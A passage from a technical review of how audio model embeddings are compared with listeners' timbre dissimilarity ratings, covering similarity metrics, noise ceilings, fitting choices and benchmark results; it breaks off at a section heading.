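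The figure of 0.88 makes the regression look like stronger evidence than it is. Of the 105 pairs, 14 matched a recording with itself, and any of the models can predict these easily. Instrument family also correlated with all 34 acoustic measures, so the categories might capture some audible property that the measures missed. Siedenburg and colleagues consider this unlikely because the categories are so crude and the acoustic model already fits well, but their data cannot rule it out. In the mixed set, adding categories raised *R*² only from 0.83 to 0.86, which was not significant, but most of the categories applied only to pairs of recordings, which made up less than a quarter of that set.

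Other experiments make the interpretation more plausible. Siedenburg and colleagues describe a study by Halpern and colleagues (2004) in which musicians rated the dissimilarity of instruments they heard and of instruments they only imagined after seeing the names. The two sets of ratings correlated at .84. The musicians may have imagined the sounds accurately, but they could also have compared what they knew about the instruments in both cases.

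Lemaitre and colleagues (2010) asked people to sort everyday sounds into groups. *The Semantics of Timbre* (Saitis and Weinzierl, 2019) reports that nonexperts sorted mainly by what had made each sound and used timbre only when they could not identify the source. Musicians and other experts relied more on timbre. The question listeners are asked also seems to affect how they judge sounds. Saitis and Siedenburg found that listeners relied mainly on acoustic properties when rating differences in brightness, and did so more than when rating dissimilarity in general.

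A model can therefore match timbre ratings for more than one reason. An instrument classifier might place the marimba near the vibraphone because it learned their categories. A model that represented their acoustics perfectly could place them farther apart than listeners do and get a lower score.

### Geometric replies

Shepard replied to Tversky in his 1987 article, which proposed a law linking generalization to psychological distance. According to Siedenburg and colleagues, he suggested that the problems Tversky identified might occur only for objects whose dimensions people can easily attend to separately. People can do this with the pitch of a tone and the position of a cross on a screen, but pitch and loudness tend to interfere with each other. The dimensions of timbre also interfere, so timbre should be a favourable case for a spatial model.

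Melara and colleagues (1992) tested both combinations by telling some people to judge overall similarity and others to attend to each dimension separately. Judgments of overall similarity best fitted straight-line distance, in which differences of 3 and 4 combine to 5, while judgments of separate dimensions best fitted a sum, in which they combine to 7. This happened even for pitch and loudness. Siedenburg and colleagues take it as evidence against Shepard's suggestion, because people had a choice about what to compare. But the sum also obeys the rules of distance, so the experiment shows that people can change how they combine differences, not that similarity isn't a distance.

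Nosofsky (1986) replied by letting the weights of the dimensions depend on the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) summarizes his finding that distances can match human judgments very well if each context has its own weights. Suppose a sound differs from one neighbour by 3 units of attack and from another by 3 units of brightness. With a weight of 4 on attack and 1 on brightness, the distances are 6 and 3. Swapping the weights makes them 3 and 6, so the nearest neighbour changes although no point has moved.

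Letting the weights vary can explain the reversal between Sweden and Hungary. It can also explain an asymmetry if the first item in a pair sets the weights, because reversing the pair then changes them. But researchers who choose the weights after seeing the ratings can fit almost any pattern, so for a real test they have to predict the weights beforehand.

Born and colleagues used judgments in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers grouped the two chosen images with each of the six remaining images in turn, which gave six groups of three per trial. A model had to identify the unchosen image in each group as the odd one out, given the central image as context.

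They tested three image encoders, trained with labels, with captions or on images alone, and a version of each that other researchers had already adjusted to match human similarity judgments. For images *i* and *j* in context *c*, they computed similarity as

*s*(*i*, *j* | *c*) = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*(*c*) *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the embeddings after a learned adjustment that is the same in every context. A small network uses the central image to compute the matrix *A*(*c*), which gives some directions in the latent space more weight than others. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model grouped the two vehicles and picked the dog as the odd one out. With a deer in the centre, it grouped the two images containing animals and picked the canoe, as people had done.

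Adding context improved accuracy for all six encoders, by up to 15 percent over a model with only the fixed adjustment. The improvement held on trials not used in training. However, people in the original experiment chose the images most like the central one rather than an odd one out, so a model without access to the central image lacked information that defined the correct answer. Part of the improvement was therefore to be expected, and the result does not show how much the perceived similarity of the dog and the cart itself depends on context.

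The formula also gives the same result when *i* and *j* are swapped. Born and colleagues note that tasks with a reference image would need an asymmetric comparison. Explaining the order effect for chimeric sounds would also require one, perhaps with the first sound as the context.

### Whose perception the ratings measure

Many timbre ratings come from trained musicians. All 48 listeners who rated dissimilarity for Siedenburg and colleagues were musicians, as were Krumhansl's. In the 1995 experiment by McAdams and colleagues, musical training mainly made ratings more consistent, so the bias from using musicians may be fairly mild for orchestral sounds.

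A listener's expertise may matter more for electronic sounds. Queen Mary University of London's *Metaphors We Listen With* describes an experiment by Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2021) with sounds from FM synthesis, in which one oscillator rapidly varies the frequency of another. When rating dissimilarity, musicians and people with synthesizer experience organized these sounds differently from nonexperts, but the groups described them in much the same words. A generative model can also produce sounds without a recognizable source, and musicians' ratings of those sounds may poorly predict what other people hear.

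Language seems to make little difference to how people judge timbre, at least between Greek and English. Zacharakis and colleagues (2014, 2015) used 23 notes from acoustic, electromechanical and electronic instruments. Musically experienced native speakers of each language rated how dissimilar the notes were, and other groups rated them on scales such as "bright" and "rough". According to Saitis and Weinzierl, the Greek and English dissimilarity ratings gave very similar three-dimensional maps. The descriptions were also largely similar, although speakers of the two languages used some words differently. English speakers used "sharp" much as they used "brilliant", while Greek speakers used its equivalent more for roughness.

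This is good evidence that the maps do not depend on the vocabulary of one language, but weaker evidence that they are universal, because both groups were musically experienced and only European languages were tested. Giragama and colleagues (2003) tested speakers of English, Japanese, Bengali and Sinhala. A single two-dimensional map fit all four groups, but the experiment used only six electronic sounds, or 15 pairs.

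Alluri and Toiviainen (2012) found that Indian and Western listeners described the timbre of Indian and Western pop music along similar dimensions. Listeners seemed to use more dimensions for music from their own culture, which suggests that familiarity lets people hear finer distinctions. However, they described whole excerpts with many instruments rather than rating pairs of notes. Saitis and Weinzierl consider the cross-cultural evidence limited.

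### What an average rating can stand for

Researchers usually average the ratings of each pair over listeners, and often over both presentation orders, before comparing them with a model. This produces a symmetric table with one number per pair. For familiar orchestral notes, this averaging loses little that experiments have detected, because order has no reliable effect and listeners agree fairly well. The table is then a reasonable target for distances in a latent space, although it does not measure acoustic perception alone.

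For less familiar sounds, an average rating can be stable without describing a typical listener. Suppose half the listeners rate a pair 2 because the sounds are equally bright, and half rate it 8 because only one is a recognizable instrument. The average is 5, and a new group split the same way would produce it again. In the mixed set, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94, although individual listeners agreed so little on pairs of a recording and a chimera. If two listeners' ratings correlate at 0.3, the averages of two groups of 24 such listeners should correlate at about 0.91, by the standard formula for the reliability of averages.

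Averages of this kind also don't show how closely a model could match an individual listener, which is separate from the noise ceiling for matching the group. To find out how a sound between flute and trumpet compares with a real flute, researchers would need to collect ratings of the pair in both orders and report how much listeners disagree, along with the average.

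## Measuring agreement between a model and listeners

A timbre experiment produces a table of ratings, one for each pair of sounds. To test a model, researchers build a corresponding table from its embeddings and compute how well the two agree. Each step involves choices, and some of them can change which model appears to match listeners better.

### From recordings to a table of distances

Tian and colleagues published software for the whole procedure. It starts by passing every recording through the model. Many models compute an embedding for each short window of sound, so longer notes get more embeddings. Measuring the distance between two notes requires descriptions of equal size.

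One way to compare notes of different lengths is to average each note's embeddings over time. The average doesn't depend on the order of the windows, so it loses part of what distinguishes a sharp attack from a slow one. The other way is to add silence to the end of the shorter note. This keeps the order of events, but part of the longer note then lines up with silence, so a difference in duration can count as a difference in timbre. For a model with a fixed two-second window, Tian and colleagues also had to shorten the longest notes.

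The next choice is the distance. For embeddings *x* and *y*, the Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them, and the cosine distance depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √( Σₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² )

*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − Σₖ*x*ₖ*y*ₖ / (‖*x*‖‖*y*‖)

Here ‖*x*‖ is the distance of *x* from the origin, which cosine distance ignores. For example, if three sounds lie at (1, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 0), the first is closer to the third by Euclidean distance (1.0, compared with 2.8 to the second) but closer to the second by cosine distance (0, compared with 0.29 to the third).

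Computing this distance for every pair of sounds gives a symmetric table, so each pair is counted only once. Tian and colleagues rescale the distances and the ratings to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset. They compare only pairs of sounds from the same experiment, because no listener rated pairs from different experiments.

### Scores that compare the tables

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the entries of each table in the same order and correlates the two lists. The correlation is usually Spearman's, which uses only ranks. With *m* pairs and no ties, it is

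ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

where δ is the difference between a pair's rank in the ratings and its rank in the model's distances. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because there is seldom a reason to expect distances and dissimilarities to be proportional. The price is that RSA ignores any stretching of the distances that keeps their order.

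Spearman's correlation can also favour crude models, such as one that gives each pair of instruments one of two values, depending on whether they belong to the same family. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two models of this kind scored higher than the model that had generated the data. The true model came first when they used Kendall's τ_A instead. This measure compares every two entries of the table and counts how often the model and the data order them the same way. It then subtracts the number of opposite orders, ignoring ties, and divides by the total number of comparisons, with ties included.

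Mean absolute error (MAE) compares the values themselves. If *r*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled rating of sounds *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled distance,

MAE = (1/*m*) Σ |*r*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢⱼ|

A lower MAE means closer agreement. MAE ignores whether the errors change the order of the sounds, and it depends heavily on the rescaling. If one odd sound makes the largest distance ten times the typical one, most of the other rescaled distances end up near 0.1, and the error is large even if the model orders every pair correctly.

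Triplet agreement is the share of cases in which a model and listeners agree on which of two sounds is closer to a reference sound. Tian and colleagues count only cases in which the listeners' two ratings differ by more than 0.1, since smaller differences may not be audible. With 16 sounds, there are 105 comparisons for each reference and 1,680 in all, before these exclusions. The score does not depend on how large the model's differences are. Unlike RSA, triplet agreement also never compares two pairs without a sound in common, such as flute and oboe with harp and trumpet.

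Tian and colleagues also use normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from web search that gives most weight to the sounds the model ranks closest to the reference. To compute it, they divide each sound's rated similarity to the reference by log₂(rank + 1), where rank is the sound's position in the model's ranking, and add up the results. They then divide this total by the highest total that any ranking could reach.

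### When the scores disagree

Suppose listeners rate three sounds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from a reference, and two models give these distances:

| | Sound A | Sound B | Sound C | MAE | Triplet agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | | |
| Model X | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 2 of 3 |
| Model Y | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 3 of 3 |

Model X has errors of 0, 0.2 and 0.22, which average 0.14. Model Y has errors of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.17, so X has the lower MAE. But X wrongly places C slightly closer than B, while Y puts all three in the right order. Y's distances are the squares of the ratings, a distortion that doesn't affect any rank-based score.

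X's distances get the order wrong by only 0.02, but triplet agreement counts this as a full error because its margin applies to the listeners' ratings, not the model's distances. NDCG penalizes the error much less. If similarity is 1 minus the rating, X still has an NDCG of 0.96 because it ranks the closest sound correctly.

Which model is better depends on its use. A search tool that lists the sounds most similar to a given one needs only the order of the distances, so Y would work perfectly. A slider that moves in equal perceived steps also needs their sizes. Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern with the joint time-frequency scattering transform, a spectral representation that did moderately well on the rank-based scores but poorly on MAE. They suggest that its distances may be stretched relative to human perception.

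### Comparing two maps

Some researchers compare a model with the map that multidimensional scaling produces from listeners' ratings, instead of with the ratings themselves. Let *X* hold the sounds' coordinates on this map and *Y* their coordinates in the latent space, with one row per sound and each set of coordinates centred on its mean.

Procrustes analysis rotates, reflects and resizes one map to fit the other, then measures the remaining mismatch:

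*m*² = min ‖*X* − *cYQ*‖²

Here *Q* is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and *c* is a scaling factor. The double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between all matching coordinates. Researchers usually first scale *X* so that its squared coordinates add up to 1, which makes 0 a perfect fit and 1 the worst. The residual doesn't depend on the position, size or orientation of the maps. Because the differences are squared, a single badly placed sound can dominate it. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the share of the variation in the human map that the fitted model map explains, so a higher value means a better fit.

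Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the maps one dimension at a time, usually after such a rotation. For the sounds' coordinates *x* and *y* on a matching dimension,

φ = Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / √(Σ*x*ᵢ² Σ*y*ᵢ²)

The congruence coefficient ignores how far each dimension is stretched, so it does not penalise a model that exaggerates brightness compared with attack. Unlike a correlation, it also does not subtract the averages. If the coordinates are not centred first, values of 4, 5 and 6 on one map and 6, 5 and 4 on the other have a congruence of 0.95, although the order is reversed.

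Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses neither distances nor individual dimensions. In its linear form, it first computes a table of inner products for each map, *G* = *XXᵀ* and *H* = *YYᵀ*. An entry is large and positive if two sounds lie in the same direction from the centre, and negative if they lie in opposite directions. CKA then compares the tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ*H*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ² Σᵢⱼ *H*ᵢⱼ²)

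This linear form is identical to an older statistic, the RV coefficient. Other versions of CKA replace the inner products with another measure of similarity. Linear CKA scores lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot show that a model has reversed the listeners' arrangement, as *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) points out.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the sounds are most spread out. Suppose the listeners' map has two uncorrelated dimensions, attack and brightness, and the sounds are three times as spread out along attack. A model that reproduces attack exactly but replaces brightness with unrelated numbers of the same spread still has a CKA of 81/82, or about 0.99.

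With few sounds and long embeddings, even meaningless embeddings can score well. If an embedding is a long list of random numbers, all sounds end up about equally far apart. Such an embedding has a CKA of about √(3/15), or 0.45, with a map of 16 sounds spread equally over three dimensions. This happens because the diagonals of the two tables hold each sound's squared distance from the centre, which is never negative.

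The modified RV coefficient uses the same formula but leaves out the diagonal, where *i* = *j*, which removes most of the spurious agreement. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) describes a simulation with 20 items and two sets of 100 unrelated variables, in which the modified coefficient stayed around 0. Like the original, the modified coefficient is unaffected by position, size and rotation, but it also leaves out each sound's distance from the centre.

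Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a remedy that works for any measure. They repeatedly shuffle the pairing of items between the two systems and compute the score each time. The real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. Researchers who report the best of many network layers should also take the best layer in each shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. After this correction, much of the apparent convergence between vision and language models on CKA and similar measures disappeared, although the models still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

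The same caution applies to audio. Tian and colleagues tested two or four versions of each representation, combining two distances with one or two ways of handling length. Reporting only the best version would favour representations with four versions, so they order the results by the average across versions.

### Twelve synthesizer sounds

Hayes, Brosnahan and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Similarities in Neural Timbre Embeddings*, applied three of these measures to Mel2Mel, the synthesizer by Kim and colleagues. Mel2Mel learns a position for each instrument label, adjusting it only to reproduce spectrograms more accurately, so listeners have no influence on these positions. It has no encoder that turns a recording into a point.

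The sounds were twelve tones from FM synthesis. Thirty people rated how dissimilar the tones were, and multidimensional scaling turned these ratings into a three-dimensional map. Twenty-four English speakers from the same group also rated each tone on 30 adjectives collected from a forum about modular synthesizers. Factor analysis reduced these ratings to a two-dimensional semantic map. Hayes and colleagues trained one version of Mel2Mel with two latent dimensions and another with three, and compared each with the human map that had the same number of dimensions.

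| Human map | Congruence (higher is better) | Procrustes residual *m*² (lower is better) | Modified RV (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic, 2 dimensions | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0.683 |
| Dissimilarity, 3 dimensions | 0.923 | 0.721 | 0.325 |

The model matches perceived dissimilarity better than the adjectives do when agreement is measured by congruence, but clearly worse on the other two measures. Hayes and colleagues report statistical significance only for the Procrustes fit to the semantic map (*p* < .001), using a test that shuffles the sounds.

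The Procrustes and RV results seem more trustworthy than the congruence values. A rotation has one free angle in two dimensions but three in three dimensions, so unrelated maps can fit each other better in three. The fit to the dissimilarity map is worse despite this advantage. The congruence values are also surprisingly high. Congruence computed over all centred coordinates together equals √(1 − *m*²) for the usual scaling, which would give 0.75 and 0.53. Hayes and colleagues do not explain how they combined the dimensions or whether they centred them, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

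These results do not establish that Mel2Mel represents the meaning of adjectives better than it represents perceived similarity. The two rows differ in the human data, the number of dimensions and the trained model. Another training run might also have arranged the twelve sounds differently, as happened when Syrota and colleagues trained their models of gene activity twice. Hayes and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

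### The noise ceiling

Listeners disagree with one another, so even a model that captured everything they have in common would not reach a correlation of 1 with their ratings. The noise ceiling is the correlation such a model would reach. Without it, one cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.7 reflects a poor model or noisy ratings.

Nili and colleagues estimate a range for the ceiling when a score is the average correlation between a model and individual listeners. For the upper end, they correlate each listener's table with the average of all listeners' tables, including that listener's own. This estimate is slightly too high because each listener's own noise is part of the average. For the lower end, they leave that listener out, which makes the estimate slightly too low because the remaining average is noisy. If a model scores below this range, a better model could explain more of the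 judgments. If a model reaches the range but the range is low, finding any remaining faults in the model requires better data.

Many timbre studies compare a model with the average ratings instead. Researchers can then divide the listeners at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average tables. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* does this with brain recordings, repeating the split 100 times. If the correlation is *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full group's average as

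*R* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

The ceiling is √*R* because *R* describes the agreement between two noisy averages, while a model's distances contain no listener noise. If the halves correlate at 0.8, then *R* is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94. A model that scores 0.7 has reached 0.7/0.94, or about 74 percent, of the ceiling. For cases in which both sides are noisy, *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) gives a more general correction that divides the score by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

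The ceiling on a model's correlation with listeners depends on whether the model should predict a group's average ratings or one listener's. In Siedenburg and colleagues' mixed set of recordings and artificial hybrids, two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94, so the ceiling for predicting one group's average is about √0.94, or 0.97. When listeners compared a recording with a hybrid, two listeners' ratings correlated at only about 0.3, so the ceiling for predicting one listener's ratings of those pairs is about √0.3, or 0.55.

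Disagreement between people also limits how accurately a model can predict triplet choices. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimated this limit for a large experiment in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. Thirty people judged the same 1,000 triplets. On average, a person's choice matched the most common choice of the other 29 in 67.8 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. A model with 60 percent accuracy would therefore be within 8 percentage points of the limit.

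Tian and colleagues do not report a noise ceiling. Their ratings are already averaged over listeners, so the ceiling cannot be estimated by leaving out individual listeners or splitting the group. However, their collection includes a few sets of sounds that two separate groups rated, such as the mixed set and the notes rated by Greek and English speakers. The triplet agreement between two such groups would give a rough and somewhat low estimate of the ceiling for those sounds.

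A high ceiling means only that the ratings are repeatable. If recognizing the instruments affects all listeners' ratings in the same way, a model has to reproduce that effect to reach the ceiling, even if the researchers wanted to measure only the sound.

### Scoring the space as it is, or after fitting

So far, the model's distances have come directly from its latent space. Researchers can also first adjust the embeddings to match human judgments. If *X* now holds the embeddings, Avitan and Golan multiply them by a matrix *W* and compute the similarities as

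*S* = (*XW*)(*XW*)ᵀ

When *W* leaves the embeddings unchanged, this is the raw comparison. Otherwise, researchers fit *W* to predict as many human judgments as possible, then test it on items not used in the fitting. A diagonal *W* only stretches or shrinks each dimension, while a full *W* can also mix them. Procrustes analysis also involves some fitting, but it only moves, rotates and resizes the whole map, so the relative distances stay the same.

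The raw score tests the distances that a search tool or slider uses. A fitted score tests whether the embeddings contain the information needed to reproduce human judgments, even if that information barely affects the raw distances. For example, an instrument classifier might encode brightness only weakly, in one direction out of hundreds. Fitting could amplify that direction and produce a good score, but a musician using the original space would not benefit.

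Fitting also makes it harder to tell models apart. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 image models to 4.5 million odd-one-out judgments. With a full *W*, several came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. They then ran simulations. In each simulation, they used one fitted model to generate artificial judgments as noisy as real ones, and fitted all 20 models to these from scratch. The model that had generated the judgments should have predicted them best.

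With a few thousand triplets, less than 20 percent of the simulations correctly identified the model that had produced the judgments. Even with 4.2 million triplets, less than 80 percent did. Limiting every model to 500 dimensions, so that all had the same number of weights to fit, did not help. The models that fitting had changed most were especially hard to identify, because other models often predicted their judgments better than they did themselves. Less flexible fitting improved identification but made the predictions worse.

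Timbre data are much scarcer. For an embedding of 512 numbers, a full *W* has 262,144 weights, about 100 for every rating in the collection by Tian and colleagues. They score the embeddings without any fitting, so their results apply to the distances the models themselves provide.

Testing models on new items does not fully solve the problem, which arose in Avitan and Golan's study even though they tested every model on images it had not been fitted to. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) found a related problem in comparisons between brains, using data with a known amount of shared structure. A flexible transformation could raise the measured agreement above the true value. A rotation cannot do this when the comparison is based on distances, because it leaves them unchanged.

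### Matching scores and shared representations

Researchers often take a high agreement score as evidence that a model represents items as people do. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested this kind of inference by deliberately changing the internals of small networks. They trained the networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave half of them an additional objective that made individual units specialize in one digit. In the other networks, units responded to several digits to varying degrees.

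Networks with and without specialists both recognized about 98.5 percent of the digits. Their average RSA scores against ordinary networks were 0.961 with specialists and 0.958 without, and their CKA scores were both 0.976. But they used different internal connections, and the networks with specialists were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28 compared with 32 percent). The scores correctly reflected that the networks arranged the images in the same way, but they did not show how the networks produced that arrangement or fully predict how they would handle unusual inputs. A timbre model could likewise match listeners on clean single notes and still respond differently from them to a noisy recording.

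A low score can also mislead. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu and Issa, 2026) considers networks that represent more features than they have units, so that each unit helps represent several. It proves that RSA, CKA and linear regression scores then depend on how each network packs its features into its units, as well as on what the features are. Two networks with identical features can therefore score lower than two that share only some. An audio model might represent attack and brightness as separate features and still match listeners poorly because of the packing. That would matter to a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned, but it would not help the musician, because the slider moves through the packed space.

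The choice of measure may matter less than these disagreements suggest. Studdiford and colleagues found that RSA and CKA correlated highly with their Procrustes score across 77 language models. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic arrangement of vowels. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Part of this agreement came from untrained networks, which ranked near the bottom on all three measures. Among the 16 trained models and simple spectral representations, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91.

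The choice of vowels made a larger difference. On average, trained speech and audio models beat simple spectral representations by 0.0545 in RSA score. But this advantage differed by an average of 0.146 between two random selections of five English vowels, more than twice the average advantage. The ranking of the trained and spectral representations was also less consistent with fewer vowels. The average correlation between rankings from different selections was 0.31 with five vowels and 0.84 with 14.

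Most timbre experiments use between 11 and 24 sounds, so the ranking of models may be fairly stable within a single experiment, although vowels are only a rough guide to instruments. The size of a model's advantage is less certain, because replacing a few sounds could change it considerably, even with the same listeners and the same formula.

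## How well audio embeddings match timbre ratings

Tian and colleagues compared 18 audio representations with listeners' ratings. Many of the trained networks did worse than mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of spectral shape computed by a fixed formula without training. The best results came from style embeddings, which describe a sound by statistics of a network's inner activations instead of its final output.

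### The sounds and the representations

Each of the 21 datasets contains 11 to 24 sounds. The ratings are averaged over 6 to 40 listeners, who typically had some musical background. The sounds include recorded instrument notes, synthesizer tones and hybrids. One dataset has only simulated clarinet notes, and another has only the first 80 milliseconds or so of each note.

At least 86 of the 334 sounds repeat a recording from another dataset, so the benchmark contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. For example, Greek and English speakers rated the same sounds, and Lakatos built his combined set from his other two.

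Three of the representations use fixed formulas: MFCCs, a set of spectrograms at several resolutions, and joint time-frequency scattering, which describes how energy varies over time and frequency together. Ten are the ordinary embeddings of pretrained models. Three are from versions of CLAP, which was trained on recordings and captions, and two are from versions of CDPAM, which was trained on people's judgments of audio quality. Four are from models that compress audio into short codes (two versions of Encodec, the Descript Audio Codec and Music2Latent). The last is from an autoencoder that was trained on piano music and produces the same representation when a sound shifts in pitch or time.

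Two more are style embeddings from one of the CLAP models. The remaining three come from a network that Tian and colleagues trained to estimate the settings of Vital, a software synthesizer, from its sound. They generated 500,000 sounds by varying the pitch and ten settings, such as the waveform and the volume envelope, but did not train the network to predict the pitch. The network's task embedding is the list of 256 numbers from which it predicts the settings, and the other two are style embeddings from earlier layers.

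### How to compute a style embedding

Each layer of such a network has many channels. A channel responds to one kind of pattern and has an activation at every position in the spectrogram, that is, at every combination of time and frequency. Let *F*ᵢ(*p*) be the activation of channel *i* at position *p*. One kind of style embedding, which Gatys and colleagues developed for images, multiplies the activations of every two channels and adds up the products over all positions:

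*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*)*F*ⱼ(*p*)

The other kind, from Huang and Belongie, keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the *P* positions:

μᵢ = (1/*P*) Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*)

σᵢ = √( (1/*P*) Σₚ (*F*ᵢ(*p*) − μᵢ)² )

For a layer with 256 channels, the first method produces 65,536 numbers and the second produces 512. Nearly half of the first method's numbers are duplicates because *G*ᵢⱼ = *G*ⱼᵢ.

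Suppose one channel has activations of 2 and 0 at two positions. If a second channel also has 2 and 0, the products of their activations sum to 4. If it has 0 and 2, they sum to 0. Both channels have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in either case, so only the Gatys embedding depends on whether the channels are active at the same position. Swapping the positions for both channels changes neither embedding.

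Tian and colleagues tried style embeddings partly because these do not depend on position. A clarinet note that begins a tenth of a second later has the same timbre, but an embedding that stores positions may count the delay as a difference. *TimberAgent* (2026), which uses the Gatys statistics to find settings for music effects, cites research on sound texture that connects such statistics with timbre.

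Discarding position in frequency seems riskier, because brightness depends on where in the spectrum the energy lies. Some of this information can survive, since a single activation in a later layer depends on a large part of the spectrogram. The activation can therefore reflect the balance between low and high frequencies, or the shape of an attack.

The other reason for trying style embeddings was that they combine several layers, which represent patterns at different levels of detail. Tian and colleagues used five layers of their own network and nine blocks of CLAP. They did not test ignoring position and using more layers separately, so either or both could explain the advantage of style embeddings.

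### "Remarkably outperform" or "marginal gains"

The Huang embedding from CLAP ranked first. Style embeddings also clearly improved on the ordinary embeddings of both networks, although the networks differ in design and training. The final paper's abstract says style embeddings "remarkably outperform" the other representations, but the abstract on Zenodo, a research archive, reports "marginal gains" for CLAP and for the synthesizer network's style embeddings.

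The two abstracts describe different sets of results. The Zenodo abstract by Tian and colleagues mentions ten pretrained models and style embeddings only from the synthesizer network, which matches the draft that conference reviewers read. In the published reviews, one reviewer repeats the phrase "marginal gains", and another asks for style embeddings from CLAP. The final version added two CLAP style embeddings, including the one that performed best, so the stronger claim seems to depend largely on that addition.

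Tian and colleagues plot the scores without printing their values, so it is hard to tell how far the top score is ahead of the others. The draft described a correlation of 0.4 as high agreement, but one reviewer doubted that it would count as high in other fields.

The synthesizer network also had a small advantage over the pretrained models. Tian and colleagues saved several versions of it during its first pass through the training data and used some of the timbre ratings to choose the best one. They scored that version on the remaining ratings, which avoids the worst selection bias, but they did not select versions of the pretrained models this way.

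### Why some representations match poorly

MFCCs describe spectral shape, which strongly affects perceived dissimilarity, and contain little else. A large network's embedding may contain the same information along with much that listeners ignore when they compare two notes, and all of it affects a raw distance between embeddings. This could explain why a formula with 40 coefficients outperforms many trained models, though Tian and colleagues did not test it.

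CDPAM's poor result is more surprising, because CDPAM was trained partly on people's judgments. Those judgments concerned distortions of speech, such as added noise, reverberation and compression. Tian and colleagues suggest that the change from speech to music may explain the result. They also cite research on images in which similarity learned for one kind of change did not carry over to another. Human judgments used in training seem to help only if they concern differences like those in the test.

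The spectrograms at several resolutions also matched the ratings poorly. Tian and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that spectrogram distances represent pitch badly, but a reviewer objected that the sounds in each dataset have the same pitch. This is true of all but the two datasets from Greek and English speakers, so pitch is unlikely to be the main reason.

Distances from joint time-frequency scattering differed from the ratings mostly in scale, so rescaling them could improve the fit without changing which sounds are nearest to each other.

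Surprisingly, the version of Encodec trained on many kinds of audio matched listeners' timbre ratings better than the version trained only on music. Music2Latent, which compresses audio strongly and was trained on both music and speech, also did well. Tian and colleagues suggest that strong compression and varied data force a model to discard irrelevant detail. The two versions of Encodec differ in both compression and training data, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

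The synthesizer network's style embeddings reached high agreement with the timbre ratings early in training and kept it through 100 passes over the data, but its task embedding gradually lost agreement. Tian and colleagues call this loss overfitting. However, the network's errors on new synthesizer sounds had levelled off, so it had not simply memorized its training examples. More likely, the last layer became specialized in Vital's ten settings, and differences between settings need not correspond to differences that people hear.

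### Percentages on the same benchmark

*FM Synthesizer Audio-Parameter Shared Embeddings* (Braun and Finkelstein, 2026) gives exact scores for several representations on this benchmark. Braun and Finkelstein trained three audio encoders to match sounds from the Yamaha DX7, a synthesizer whose six oscillators modulate one another, with the settings that produced them. The encoders had the same design, but each was trained alongside a different network for the settings. The ranges in the table cover embeddings from different stages of the same model.

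| Representation | Triplet agreement |
|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 70.8–71.8% |
| DX7 audio encoder, trained with a Transformer | 71.0–71.3% |
| DX7 audio encoder, trained with a graph network | 68.4–69.3% |
| DX7 audio encoder, trained with a Highway network | 68.1–68.7% |
| MFCCs | 68.7% |
| PANNs, trained on the AudioSet collection | 61.4% |
| Chance | 50% |

LAION-CLAP beats MFCCs by only two or three percentage points. The three DX7 encoders differ from one another by about as much, even though they share a design, and each score comes from a single training run. The lead is therefore weak evidence that CLAP represents timbre better than MFCCs do.

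PANNs scored seven to ten points lower than the DX7 encoders. Its network is similar to theirs and slightly more expressive, so the gap probably comes from the training. The DX7 encoders learned only from sounds at middle C, which may have helped them because 15 of the 21 datasets use that note or the E-flat just above it.

These percentages convert to Kendall correlations. If there are no ties, a model that orders a share *p* of comparisons correctly has a correlation of 2*p* − 1, which is about 0.44 for LAION-CLAP at its best, 0.37 for MFCCs and 0.23 for PANNs.

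### How much better a model could do

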